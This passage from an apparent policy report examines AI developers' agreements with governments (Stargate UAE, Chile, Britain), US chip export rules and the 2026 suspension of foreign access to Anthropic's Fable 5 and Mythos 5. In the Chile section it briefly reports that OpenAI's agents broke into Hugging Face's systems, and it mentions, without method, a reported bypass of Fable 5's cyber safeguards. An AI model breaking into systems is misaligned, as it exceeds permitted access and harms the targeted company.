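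Education programmes reach fewer people but may influence them for longer. A memorandum that Greece signed in 2025 gives secondary schools ChatGPT Edu, a version of the chatbot for academic institutions. Greek start-ups working on health, climate, education and public services get access to OpenAI's technology and credits to spend on it, according to Reuters' *Greece, OpenAI agree deal to boost innovation in schools, small businesses* (2025). The credits cost OpenAI less than their face value because they buy its own product, and a start-up that builds its software on that product may become a paying customer.

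Meinhardt and colleagues cite Iceland's work with OpenAI on preserving the Icelandic language as an example of what a country without much capital can offer, in this case data. The work began in 2023, two years before OpenAI for Countries, when Icelandic volunteers helped improve GPT-4's Icelandic. Iceland gained a model that better serves the language's few hundred thousand speakers, which market demand alone might never have produced. OpenAI could stop offering the model in Iceland, but Iceland could not easily remove what the model had learned from its volunteers.

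### Stargate UAE

Stargate UAE was OpenAI's first partnership under the programme, and it has far more binding parts than any memorandum. It combines promises between the American and Emirati governments with contracts between companies. The contracts are not public, but the main terms are known from announcements and press reports.

The two governments agreed that the Emirates would get Nvidia's AI chips and other advanced American technology in return for cutting its AI ties with China and investing in Stargate's data centres in the United States, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. OpenAI did not say how much the Emirates would invest in the American sites. Its announcement mentions an Emirati pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, but the Emirates had made that pledge earlier in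 the year, and it is not specific to Stargate.

G42 builds the site in Abu Dhabi, and OpenAI operates it with the American software and cloud company Oracle, according to mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025), an official Emirati account. Cisco provides security and network connections, and Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank are also partners. IEEE ComSoc reports that G42 pays for constructing the buildings. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan, the president's brother and national security adviser, controls G42, so a company very close to the state carries much of the construction risk.

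OpenAI's announcement does not cover who owns the chips, which make up most of the cost of an AI data centre. If the partners fell out, an owner of only the buildings would need another tenant with its own chips, while an owner of both could offer the computing power to another developer, if the United States allowed it.

Reports mix three figures for the planned capacity, which makes it easy to overstate. The whole UAE–US AI Campus is meant to reach 5 gigawatts. Stargate UAE is a 1-gigawatt, $30 billion cluster within it, and its first stage is 200 megawatts. In May 2025 the partners had not finalised anything beyond this first stage.

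The two buildings for the first 200 megawatts are finished, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Engineers are starting to test the power, cooling and other systems before the site opens, and preparations for the next phase are under way. Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, reported the milestone on 8 December 2026, which left little time to meet OpenAI's target of going live that year. The 200 megawatts are a fifth of Stargate UAE's planned capacity and 4 per cent of the campus's. If the cost is spread evenly, this first stage accounts for about $6 billion.

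The expected benefits are much larger than anything the partners have guaranteed. OpenAI said the site could serve people within 2,000 miles, up to half the world's population. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said the completed cluster could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. Both statements describe possible capacity, and neither entitles an Emirati hospital or school to any particular amount of it.

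War has since changed the plan. In 2026, after American and Israeli air strikes, Iran began attacking Gulf states that host American forces. In March its attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and one in Bahrain, and in April its armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target. Six people told Reuters that the Emirates was revising its plans for the campus, and four of them said it would probably become a network of sites across the country. The Straits Times also reports plans for air defences, underground buildings and, for the most sensitive data, facilities inside mountains. G42 said work was progressing as planned, and OpenAI spoke of "good progress".

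A developer can't supply missile interceptors, so OpenAI depends on the Emirati state for protection while Emirati offices come to depend on OpenAI's models. A data centre on national soil protects a country against some foreign legal and network problems, but the episode shows that it also gives an enemy something to attack. The 2025 announcements left out this risk.

### What Abu Dhabi added in November 2026

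The agreements of November 2026 shifted the focus from building computing power to using it. In the government project, OpenAI's models help officials check permit and certificate applications against rules that Abu Dhabi has made machine-readable. Officials can trace each assessment to the rule behind it. The models run on chips in the Emirates, which OpenAI calls local inference, according to *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026).

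OpenAI and Inception42, a subsidiary of G42, signed a five-year agreement to bring OpenAI's models to Emirati government bodies, businesses and schools, and to build AI products for large organisations. Under an agreement with both companies, Mubadala, Abu Dhabi's state investment company, will use AI to look for investments and assess their risks. Lee reports that energy companies are also involved.

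The five-year term makes this agreement firmer than most of OpenAI's agreements with governments. But the models available at the end of the term will probably have little in common with those of 2026. A customer therefore needs to know whether it is entitled to the newest model or only to some OpenAI model, and whether it can leave early if a competitor produces a much better one.

### The memorandum with Chile

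Chile's agreement contains none of this infrastructure. Lincolao and Sam Altman signed the three-page memorandum in San Francisco on 16 November 2026, and OpenAI announced it the next day. El Mercurio saw the text, and Grupo de Diarios América carries its account of the main clauses:

- **Purpose.** The two sides want to improve public services, train civil servants, explore support for the science ministry's own technology, and help Chilean start-ups. The text also mentions opportunities in health, education and research, well beyond the ministry that signed it.
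- **Products.** They will explore the use of ChatGPT Work, ChatGPT Edu, the programming tool Codex, advanced models, and tools for cybersecurity and health.
- **Money and hardware.** Neither side commits to an investment or a minimum purchase, and OpenAI does not have to build anything in Chile. Any services require a separate agreement.
- **Meetings.** OpenAI's representatives will join monthly working groups with the ministry.
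- **Data.** Future contracts will set the terms for handling data and keeping information secure.

The details of what each side provides will also be settled later. Constantin reports that a joint team will set goals and draft a first work plan, and that help for start-ups could include technical advice and mentoring. The first stage is free, but public bodies that then develop specific projects will have to pay, according to El Mostrador's *Ministra Lincolao acuerda con OpenAI capacitar funcionarios y abre puerta a servicios* (2026).

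The agreement commits the two sides to little, but it still caused controversy. Opposition politicians asked whether OpenAI would get access to Chileans' personal data and why the ministry had chosen this company. Chile's comptroller, who checks the legality of government acts, gave the ministry ten days to supply background on the memorandum. Lincolao replied that the agreement doesn't involve sharing data or buying services, and that any commercial relationship would go through a public tender, according to CNN Chile's *Chile quiere jugar en las grandes ligas de la innovación global* (2026).

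Her answer fits the text, but it doesn't address the advantage OpenAI gains before any tender. Its staff will meet officials every month, learn what the ministry needs and help train the people who may later write the requirements. El Mercurio calls the memorandum a way into the Chilean state. A competitor could still win a tender on price or quality, though it would start out knowing less about the ministry.

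Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a Chilean computer scientist and winner of the country's national prize for applied science, asked whether Chile wanted to depend on a company with, in his view, so little ethics. On the day of the signing, California sued OpenAI over alleged safety failures, after a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems. Patricio Cofré, head of data and AI at the consultancy EY, welcomed the focus on training officials and simplifying services, but said the agreement would need clear rules on data and measurable results. The memorandum leaves both for later, so it is too early to say which of them is right.

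### Stargate UK and who bears the risk

Britain is the best example of what a government can lose when it has no binding contract. OpenAI announced Stargate UK with Nvidia and the British data-centre company Nscale in September 2025, then shelved it in April 2026. Meinhardt and colleagues describe this as a unilateral decision and a sharp blow to Britain's ambitions to have its own AI.

They see Stargate UK as part of a wider retreat, because OpenAI had also begun to distance itself from large projects in the United States and Norway. They suggest the company may be moving away from the Stargate infrastructure model, or may want to show financial discipline before selling shares to the public. If either explanation is right, the British government could have kept all its promises and still lost the data centre.

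The memorandum of July 2025 gave Britain no remedy, because it was not legally binding and on infrastructure committed OpenAI only to look for ways to help. The government was also protected, since it had not promised to buy anything and could still choose other suppliers. It lost mostly time and a central part of its plans, as ministers had presented the project as a step towards national computing capacity.

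The owners of a data centre bear a more direct risk. Under the plan for Stargate Norway, announced in July 2025, Nscale and the Norwegian industrial group Aker were to own the site together, with OpenAI as one of the first customers. If such a customer leaves, the owners still have the building and the debt on it. They may find another tenant quickly because demand for computing power is high, but a government that has planned its public services around one developer cannot replace that developer as easily.

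The roles were divided differently in Germany, where OpenAI announced a project with the software company SAP, whose subsidiary Delos Cloud was to run the service for public bodies on Microsoft's technology. A German agency using it would rely on a German operator as well as two American companies. In Australia, OpenAI planned its computing investment with a local data-centre operator, NextDC, outside the Stargate project. In both countries, the local company may be able to keep its part of the service going if OpenAI leaves, but it would need another developer's model.

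The Chilean opinion column *Lincolao repite el error británico con OpenAI* (El Mostrador, 2026) argues that Chile's minister knowingly repeated a mistake that the British government had made without realising it. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI has not promised Chile a data centre that it could later cancel. Chile's risk comes later, when ministries begin to pay for services and officials get used to them.

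### Anthropic, Google and the cloud companies

Britain has also signed with OpenAI's main competitors. It signed a memorandum with Anthropic in February 2025, five months before the one with OpenAI. The Anthropic memorandum covers public services, scientific research and AI security. In December 2025 Britain announced a partnership with Google DeepMind, which is based in London but owned by Google. DeepMind planned an automated laboratory for new materials in Britain and offered British scientists priority access to some of its research tools. It also agreed to do more safety research with the AI Security Institute.

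Anthropic has also signed a memorandum of cooperation with Japan's AI Safety Institute on evaluating AI models, and Iceland's education ministry has run a pilot that gives teachers access to Anthropic's Claude models. These agreements involve much less construction than OpenAI's and mainly cover testing, research and specific groups of users, so a government would lose less if the developer withdrew. Iceland has worked with both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Britain with all three developers, which shows that a memorandum need not be exclusive.

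Google also deals with governments through its cloud business, often on more precise terms. In France, S3NS, which is majority-owned by the French defence group Thales, runs services built on Google's cloud technology. This arrangement is meant to keep the data under European law and limit what foreign authorities can demand. For military and other sensitive uses, Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell systems that run without a connection to their worldwide networks, and some of these systems have no internet connection at all.

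Microsoft and Amazon have promised European customers that they will go to court to contest any order to suspend their services in Europe, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. Britain's memorandum with OpenAI contains no such promise. A company that loses in court still has to obey the order, but the promise covers the situation in which customers would most need a commitment. A government negotiating with a developer could ask for the same.

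Nvidia offers customers the most ownership. It sells complete computing centres, which it calls AI factories, along with software and open-weight models, and by June 2026 it had led or supported such projects in 25 countries. The customer can own the machines and keep a copy of the model but remains tied to Nvidia's hardware, because moving to another chip maker could mean rewriting much of its code. Stanford HAI discloses that it has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, all of which its brief covers.

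### "Democratic AI" and the Emirates

OpenAI's programme is meant to spread "democratic AI", which the company defines as AI that protects and includes long-standing democratic principles. Its examples are people's freedom to choose how they use and direct AI, preventing governments from using AI "to amass control", and a free market with real competition.

OpenAI's first partner country was the United Arab Emirates, which Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, classifies as "not free". Voters there cannot remove the national government, and the man who controls the Emirati company G42 is also responsible for national security. OpenAI nevertheless described Stargate UAE as part of an initiative "rooted in democratic values, open markets, and trusted partnerships".

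Meinhardt and colleagues report OpenAI's reply that "partnering with non-democratic governments can help them become more liberal." This could happen in a few ways. Citizens with a capable chatbot may find information that state media leave out. An office that has to link each decision to a published rule may treat applicants more equally. A foreign company can also object to abuses more easily from inside a project than from outside.

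The same tools could also make an undemocratic government stronger. A state that processes permits faster may become better at sorting through its residents' records, and better services can increase support for a government without giving anyone a vote. OpenAI's definition would restrain the government only if the company knew how officials were using its models and was willing to refuse them. That would be hard with a partner that pays for its buildings and invests in its American sites.

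Choosing the Emirates first makes more sense if "democratic" describes the supplier's side in a geopolitical contest. OpenAI offers countries an alternative to "authoritarian versions of AI", which Meinhardt and colleagues read as a response to Chinese competitors. The Emirates was a natural first partner by that standard, because it gave up its AI ties with China and committed itself to American technology. But OpenAI's own definition of "democratic" concerns what governments do to their people. Its announcement of Stargate UAE contains no condition about political rights, so the Emirates could meet all its terms without becoming more liberal.

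## How far does the US government stand behind the agreements?

The US government has not signed OpenAI's memoranda with Britain or Chile, and it has not promised that OpenAI will honour them. But it helps some American companies sell AI abroad, and it decides which countries may receive the chips that a large data centre needs. Its policy has changed several times since January 2025, so a government that signs with a developer also has to guess what the US will allow in a few years.

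### The AI Diffusion Framework

In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a set of export controls that covered almost the whole world. According to *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, restricted chips were reaching China through third countries, but American companies could not build all their data centres at home. To address both problems, officials sorted countries into three tiers.

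| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Eighteen close allies and chip-making partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | No limit within these countries |
| 2 | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates | A national cap, with more for approved companies |
| 3 | Countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Iran and Russia | Officials would normally refuse a licence |

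The administration left Greece, Portugal, Poland and the three Baltic states out of the top tier, although all are NATO members. CSIS infers that Washington wanted partners to have the staff and laws to stop chips from being resold, as well as being allies.

Each tier 2 country could import the equivalent of 49,901 Nvidia H100 chips through 2027, worth roughly $1.25 billion. The cap applied to processing power, so newer chips would have used it up faster. By CSIS's conversion, it equalled about 13,200 of Nvidia's later GB300 chips. A company from a tier 2 country that passed a security review could install up to about 84,400 GB300s by the end of 2027. At roughly 2 kilowatts a chip, including cooling and networking, that many chips would nearly fill the first 200-megawatt stage of Stargate UAE, but only about a sixth of the planned gigawatt. Under a separate allowance, American companies had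 to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States and could put no more than 7 per cent in any one tier 2 country.

The framework also covered models. A company generally needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or individual calculations, which is about ten times CSIS's estimate for GPT-4. Approved companies could send such weights to tier 1 countries without a licence, and open-weight models were exempt. CSIS warned that the exemption would push tier 2 countries towards open models, many of them Chinese. It also thought that some of these countries might build a modest AI stack together to depend less on Washington's goodwill.

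Companies and partner governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework, two days before most of the requirements took effect. But the text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a law firm's guide, describes uncertainty during that time about which parts still applied. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, removed most of the framework on 19 November 2026, including the licence category for model weights. By then Washington had shown, with the order of June 2026, that it could cut off foreign users of closed models by other means.

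### The American SI Exports Program

After abandoning the framework, the administration put more effort into promoting exports. President Trump's Executive Order 14320 of 23 July 2025 instructed the Commerce Department to support exports of complete American AI packages. The department launched the American AI Exports Program that October, according to a summary by the law firm Steptoe, *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program*.

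The programme is now called the American SI Exports Program. On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "Artificial Intelligence" (Compton 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The new name does not imply that the exported models are smarter than people, which is what "superintelligence" usually means.

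A package has to cover hardware, data pipelines and labelling, models, security and applications. Few companies make all of these, so they apply as consortia. Each consortium names one anchor member, and foreign companies can join within limits, according to DLA Piper's *Department of Commerce seeks AI technology packages for export promotion* (2026). Salesforce, for example, leads a package that combines its cloud system on American infrastructure with data-management software from Informatica. The package's AI agents run on models from Salesforce and other developers.

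Consortia submitted 78 applications between April and June 2026. On 16 November the Commerce Department named the first 33 winners, according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026). American commercial diplomats will offer foreign governments a "menu" of the winning packages. The winners also get priority in talks between governments, faster export licence reviews and priority referrals for federal financing.

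The financial help is weaker than companies might have expected. Axios' *How Trump's planned AI exports program works* (2025) described a plan to give participants federal loans and government investment. The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (July 2026) promised "coordinated federal support" but used the word "may" for each specific benefit. A referral only introduces a company to a lender, which can still refuse, and a faster licence review can still end in a rejection.

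The support also goes to the exporter. A foreign government that chooses a package from the menu gets no guarantee from the US government that the developer will finish a data centre, keep its prices down or go on supplying a model. If OpenAI had offered Stargate UK through the programme, Britain would have been no better protected against losing it.

On 30 November the department began taking applications for single deals, which need not include a complete package. This is more practical for a ministry that wants only a chatbot or a cybersecurity tool. It also moves the programme away from its original purpose, because a country that buys one American product can still use Chinese equipment for everything else.

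### The Chilean memorandum

Chile's memorandum with OpenAI appears to be the only agreement so far that its signatories have publicly linked to the American SI Exports Program. In its announcement, OpenAI says the programme supports the partnership and calls itself an "anchor partner". If this means the same as the similar official term, "anchor member", OpenAI leads one of the programme's consortia.

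The programme probably did little to bring about the agreement, because the two sides signed it on the day the Commerce Department named the first consortia. American diplomats may have helped earlier, as they do for exporters in many industries, but nobody has described any such help.

Most of the programme's benefits do not apply to the Chilean agreement either. OpenAI is not sending chips to Chile, so it has no export licence to speed up, and neither side has promised an investment that a federal lender could finance. OpenAI mainly gains a public endorsement from Washington. That could become valuable when Chilean ministries start buying services, because officials may worry that choosing a competitor, especially a Chinese one, would annoy the US government. The memorandum does not oblige them to consider Washington's reaction.

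### Chip licences for data centres abroad

The US government has much more influence over a foreign data centre than over a chatbot subscription, because sellers need a licence under American export rules to send advanced AI chips to many countries, including the Gulf states. The rules cover Nvidia's chips even though a Taiwanese company makes them.

The 2025 deal that promised the Emirates advanced chips was a political agreement, and the Commerce Department still had to authorise the shipments. In November 2025 the department announced that G42 could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. At 2 kilowatts each, these would use about 70 megawatts, or roughly a third of the power capacity of the first stage of Stargate UAE, which is part of a larger campus in Abu Dhabi. Filling the rest of the campus requires further authorisations, either for G42 or for American companies that put their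 own chips there.

The US government authorises chips in batches, so it can reconsider as the project grows. G42 can complete a building on time and still have to wait for permission to install the chips. A government that finances data centres abroad therefore bears a political risk as well as a construction risk, and a longer contract with OpenAI would not remove the political one.

An agreement with Qatar shows the kind of terms Washington now sets. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) gives a limit of 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres that American companies operate in Qatar. Operators must control physical and remote access to the sites and check their customers' identities. The Bureau of Industry and Security will monitor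 compliance.

These terms are much more generous than Qatar could have expected under the AI Diffusion Framework. If Qatar bought only GB300s, their total processing power would be about 23 times the framework's basic national cap, though the cap ran for one year less. But American companies would operate up to two-thirds of the chips, so Qatar might directly control only a minority of the computing power on its territory.

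On the same day that the Commerce Department named its 33 export consortia, it also tightened export rules by filing a regulation that requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it considers the risk of diversion to China unusually high. Companies with headquarters or a parent company in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

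Despite Singapore's partnership with OpenAI, a Singaporean data-centre company now needs a licence for chips that a nearby American competitor can receive without one. This could encourage Singapore to rent computing power from American companies even if it would prefer a local supplier.

The same regulation restricts what data centres can do with chips they already have. Worldwide, an operator needs a licence to provide a significant amount of compute to a company based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. As Morrison Foerster explain, the threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure used in American export rules. That is roughly 760 H100s or 200 GB300s, a small part of a modern AI data centre. Operators cannot avoid the limit by dividing the work among linked sites, and those already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence.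 The main exception is for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose products in an online shop.

A partner government that owns the building and the chips may therefore still need American permission to rent them to a Chinese company. The regulation also lists possible penalties for countries that tolerate evasion, including import restrictions and stricter chip licensing. This gives Washington influence over a data centre even after the chips have arrived, although enforcement depends on identifying the real customers.

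### How OpenAI works with Washington

OpenAI presents this relationship as part of its programme for governments. In a statement on security, it sets out three principles: to maintain "our technology leadership", to build an international coalition for "U.S.-built democratic AI", and to keep the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America. "Our" could refer to the company or the country, and OpenAI barely distinguishes between their interests in the statement.

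OpenAI says it consults US officials, including those in charge of export controls, about its foreign partnerships. It also describes partner countries' investments in Stargate's American sites as part of its commitment to working with Washington. A foreign government may see such an investment as the price of OpenAI's help, while OpenAI can present it to US officials as a benefit to the United States.

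For sites abroad, OpenAI promises hardware-based security, encryption, and systems that verify every request for access, even those from inside the network. No person or organisation gets access to OpenAI's internal systems or models without its direct approval. These measures protect the model weights from Chinese spies, but they also keep the weights from the host government.

OpenAI will also assess the risks before it installs a new model, and it warns that some advanced models may be unsuitable for certain locations. A country could therefore pay for a data centre where OpenAI will not run its most powerful model. The company has good reason for this policy, because stolen weights cannot be recalled. But its statement does not list these locations or give partners a right to appeal. A government that wants the newest models on its own soil would have to negotiate a binding contract for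 them.

### Foreign policy or commercial advantage?

One interpretation is that developers carry out American foreign policy through these arrangements. Washington wants other countries to use American rather than Chinese technology, and OpenAI's agreements help bring that about. The best evidence for this view is that the Emirates gave up AI ties with China to get chips, a concession OpenAI could hardly have obtained by itself. OpenAI's public statements also fit, though a company that needs export licences has a reason to say its business serves the national interest.

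The other interpretation is that developers use the government's support to win customers they would have pursued anyway. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) worry about this in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, and argue that the administration should use the programme as a tool of economic statecraft, not to approve deals that the industry would make without it.

A good deal of evidence supports their concern. OpenAI launched its programme for governments more than two months before Trump signed the export order, and Britain signed its memorandum before the export programme existed. When the Commerce Department chose Salesforce's consortium, the company already supported government work in more than 30 countries. The department also accepted 33 of 78 applications in its first round and left companies to design the packages. A government that wanted to win over a few strategically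 important countries might have started by working out what each one needed.

Official export figures do not establish how far the US government stands behind the AI agreements. In *Department of Commerce Shatters Records with $383 Billion in Advocacy Commercial Deals* (2026), the U.S. Department of Commerce credits government advocacy with deals worth more than $383 billion since January 2025, over five times the total for the same period under President Biden. That figure covers every industry, not just AI, and companies might have won some of the deals without the government's help.

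A better test is whether Washington obtained something a company would not have asked for. The Emirates' break with China passes this test, although it also removed competitors of OpenAI and Nvidia. The security checks in Qatar pass it more clearly, since they delay companies, add to their expenses and serve the American interest in keeping chips away from China. The British and Chilean memorandums contain no comparable concession to the US government. Foreign policy therefore probably explains more about the data centres in the Gulf, where chips need licences, than about OpenAI's agreements on schools and public services.

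The two interpretations are hardest to tell apart when companies help to shape the policy they carry out. American companies objected to the AI Diffusion Framework, and the administration dropped it. In November 2026 the administration imposed new chip licences on five countries even though this could cost Nvidia sales, but it exempted American data-centre companies. Stan mentions reports that the government plans to name Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic as national champions. If it does, foreign governments will find it even harder to tell whether they are negotiating with a supplier or a company acting for Washington.

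## What happened when Washington cut off foreign access in June 2026?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The public got Fable 5 back on 1 July. Washington had never before used export controls to restrict foreign access to a working AI model, and customers in allied countries had no warning.

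### From launch to restoration

Anthropic had released both models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 is for the general public and blocks many hacking-related requests. Mythos 5 has fewer restrictions, and Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of companies and agencies that use it to find and repair flaws in important software.

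The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on a Friday. It covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. *License to model* (2026), a guide by the law firm HSF Kramer, reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could probably have blocked whole countries, because an internet connection usually shows a user's rough location. But location does not show citizenship, so country blocks would have missed foreign nationals inside the United States, such as a Canadian working in Texas.

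The government acted because of a reported way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards against cyberattacks. Anthropic considered the bypass too minor to justify recalling the model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding but said it would comply. Its other models stayed online throughout.

Access returned in stages:

| Period | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
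|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | The public, worldwide | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | More than 100 approved US institutions |
| From 1 July | The public, worldwide | Approved US organisations, with talks continuing about others |

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick granted the first exemption in a letter on 26 June. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), he listed the approved institutions in an annex and also cleared foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic. He did not mention Fable 5. GovConWire reported that he also did not explain how the department had chosen the institutions.

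The government lifted the licence requirement on 30 June, after 18 days. Anthropic announced that day that Fable 5 would return on 1 July, and on 1 July it confirmed that access was restored. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) instead dates Fable 5's return to 30 June. Customers who use Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud may have waited longer, because Anthropic promised them only that it would restore access as quickly as possible.

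Lutnick attached conditions when he lifted the controls. DW reports that Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The department can reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic fails to meet these conditions or if circumstances change. Anthropic also promised US officials earlier access to its most advanced models, staff to work alongside their testers, and computing power for government research, but it made no comparable promises to foreign customers.

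### How an export rule reached a running service

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect at once, without the published draft and public comments that usually come before a new regulation. According to Just Security, the department had sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. The June order was formally a licence requirement, but it had the effect of a ban because Anthropic had no licence when it took effect.

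Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. A 2018 statute lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accept that the models' reported hacking abilities give this concern some basis, but they know of no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person.

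Treating the use of a model as an export was also new. Normally something has to change hands, as when a company ships a chip abroad. Showing controlled source code to a foreign colleague in California also counts, as a "deemed export" to the colleague's home country. But users of a closed model receive only answers, while the weights stay with the developer. According to Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent*, Washington applied rules written for separate transfers of an identifiable item to a service that is always available.

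In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, however, the department had said that using software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access to controlled technology. Mayer Brown argues that Congress would hardly need such a bill if the department already had that power.

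Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the legal framework behind the government's position at least plausible on its face and suggests that some of a model's answers could count as controlled technology, for example if they contained information needed to build hacking tools. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers this argument and another based on distillation, in which a competitor asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If distillation can extract a model's abilities, giving people access to the model might amount to handing over the technology.

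The review finds neither argument convincing. Lutnick's letter controlled the models, not particular answers. The rules on deemed exports exclude finished programs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from one. It is hard to see why the possibility of copying should matter more for an AI model.

One customer, Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government on 23 June, arguing that losing Fable 5 had harmed its business and that the department had exceeded its powers. Anthropic negotiated instead. HSF Kramer sees this as a possible model for other companies because negotiating may bring faster results. The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, which restored access to Fable 5 but left open whether the department had exceeded its powers.

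### What allied users and governments lost

Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few customers can have come to depend on it. Some had already built it into their work, however, and *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that these customers' systems stopped in the middle of tasks. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that companies were especially exposed if their software switched automatically to the latest model. They generally had no claim for compensation, because the suspension resulted from Anthropic obeying the law rather than from a breakdown or bankruptcy.

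The shutdown probably did little immediate damage to Europe's economy as a whole. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026), a commentary published during the shutdown, points out that OpenAI's comparable GPT-5.5 was still available, as were open-weight models only months behind. The harm was also limited because European governments had not yet built American models deeply into public administration or critical infrastructure. The agreements that governments are signing with developers are meant to bring about that deeper integration.

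People who defend computer networks lost more because they had fewer good substitutes. Before the order, Anthropic had given Mythos to selected organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in health care, power and water, according to Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). They used it to search their own systems for weaknesses. The European Union had negotiated for weeks to get access for its cybersecurity agency, ENISA. Anthropic offered access in early June, about two months after American organisations had started using an earlier version. The order took it away within days.

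The return of Fable 5 did not solve this problem, because Mythos 5 was the model most useful to allied defenders. American organisations got Mythos 5 back first, and on 30 June Anthropic was still discussing foreign partners' access with the US government.

Britain had particular reason to feel let down. Its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and the government had a memorandum with Anthropic, but Britain received no exemption. Even a binding contract would not have kept the service running, because Anthropic could not lawfully have honoured it.

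### What allied leaders said and asked for

The British government spent the following weekend asking the White House to restore its access. A source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of special treatment, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* adds that American officials thought they were more likely to lift the restrictions for everyone than for individual allies. They later lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 for everyone.

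The G7 summit at Évian began three days after the order. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, told Fortune (2026) that the other six members were "quite annoyed and upset". Newsday (2026) reported that President Macron called the order "strictly nationalist" but was glad that American officials now recognised the dangers of frontier models. According to Stargardter's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*, Macron argued that nobody would buy American AI if they feared somebody could shut it off at any moment. France would also spend more on its own AI industry in case cooperation failed.

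The European Commission objected mainly to being treated like everyone else. "We are a trusted partner," said its technology spokesman, Thomas Regnier (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI takes centre stage at G7*). The timing was awkward because the EU was about to join Pax Silica, an American alliance to secure supplies of AI chips and critical minerals. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, avoided a public quarrel. She told the Évian lunch that both sides would gain if Europeans could use the best models, and praised American efforts to make developers release them responsibly.

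National politicians were less careful. Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands joined the calls for AI sovereignty. But Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament, thought Europe was better off without the two models because their safeguards were inadequate.

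Many of these critics called the order a "kill switch". Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, disagrees, arguing that, right or wrong, Washington was not deliberately targeting Europe or any other ally. American customers lost the same models on the same day, which supports this view. Allied governments still have reason to worry, because they lost access in a dispute between Washington and an American company. Even a government with excellent relations with the United States can therefore be cut off.

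### The trusted-partner talks

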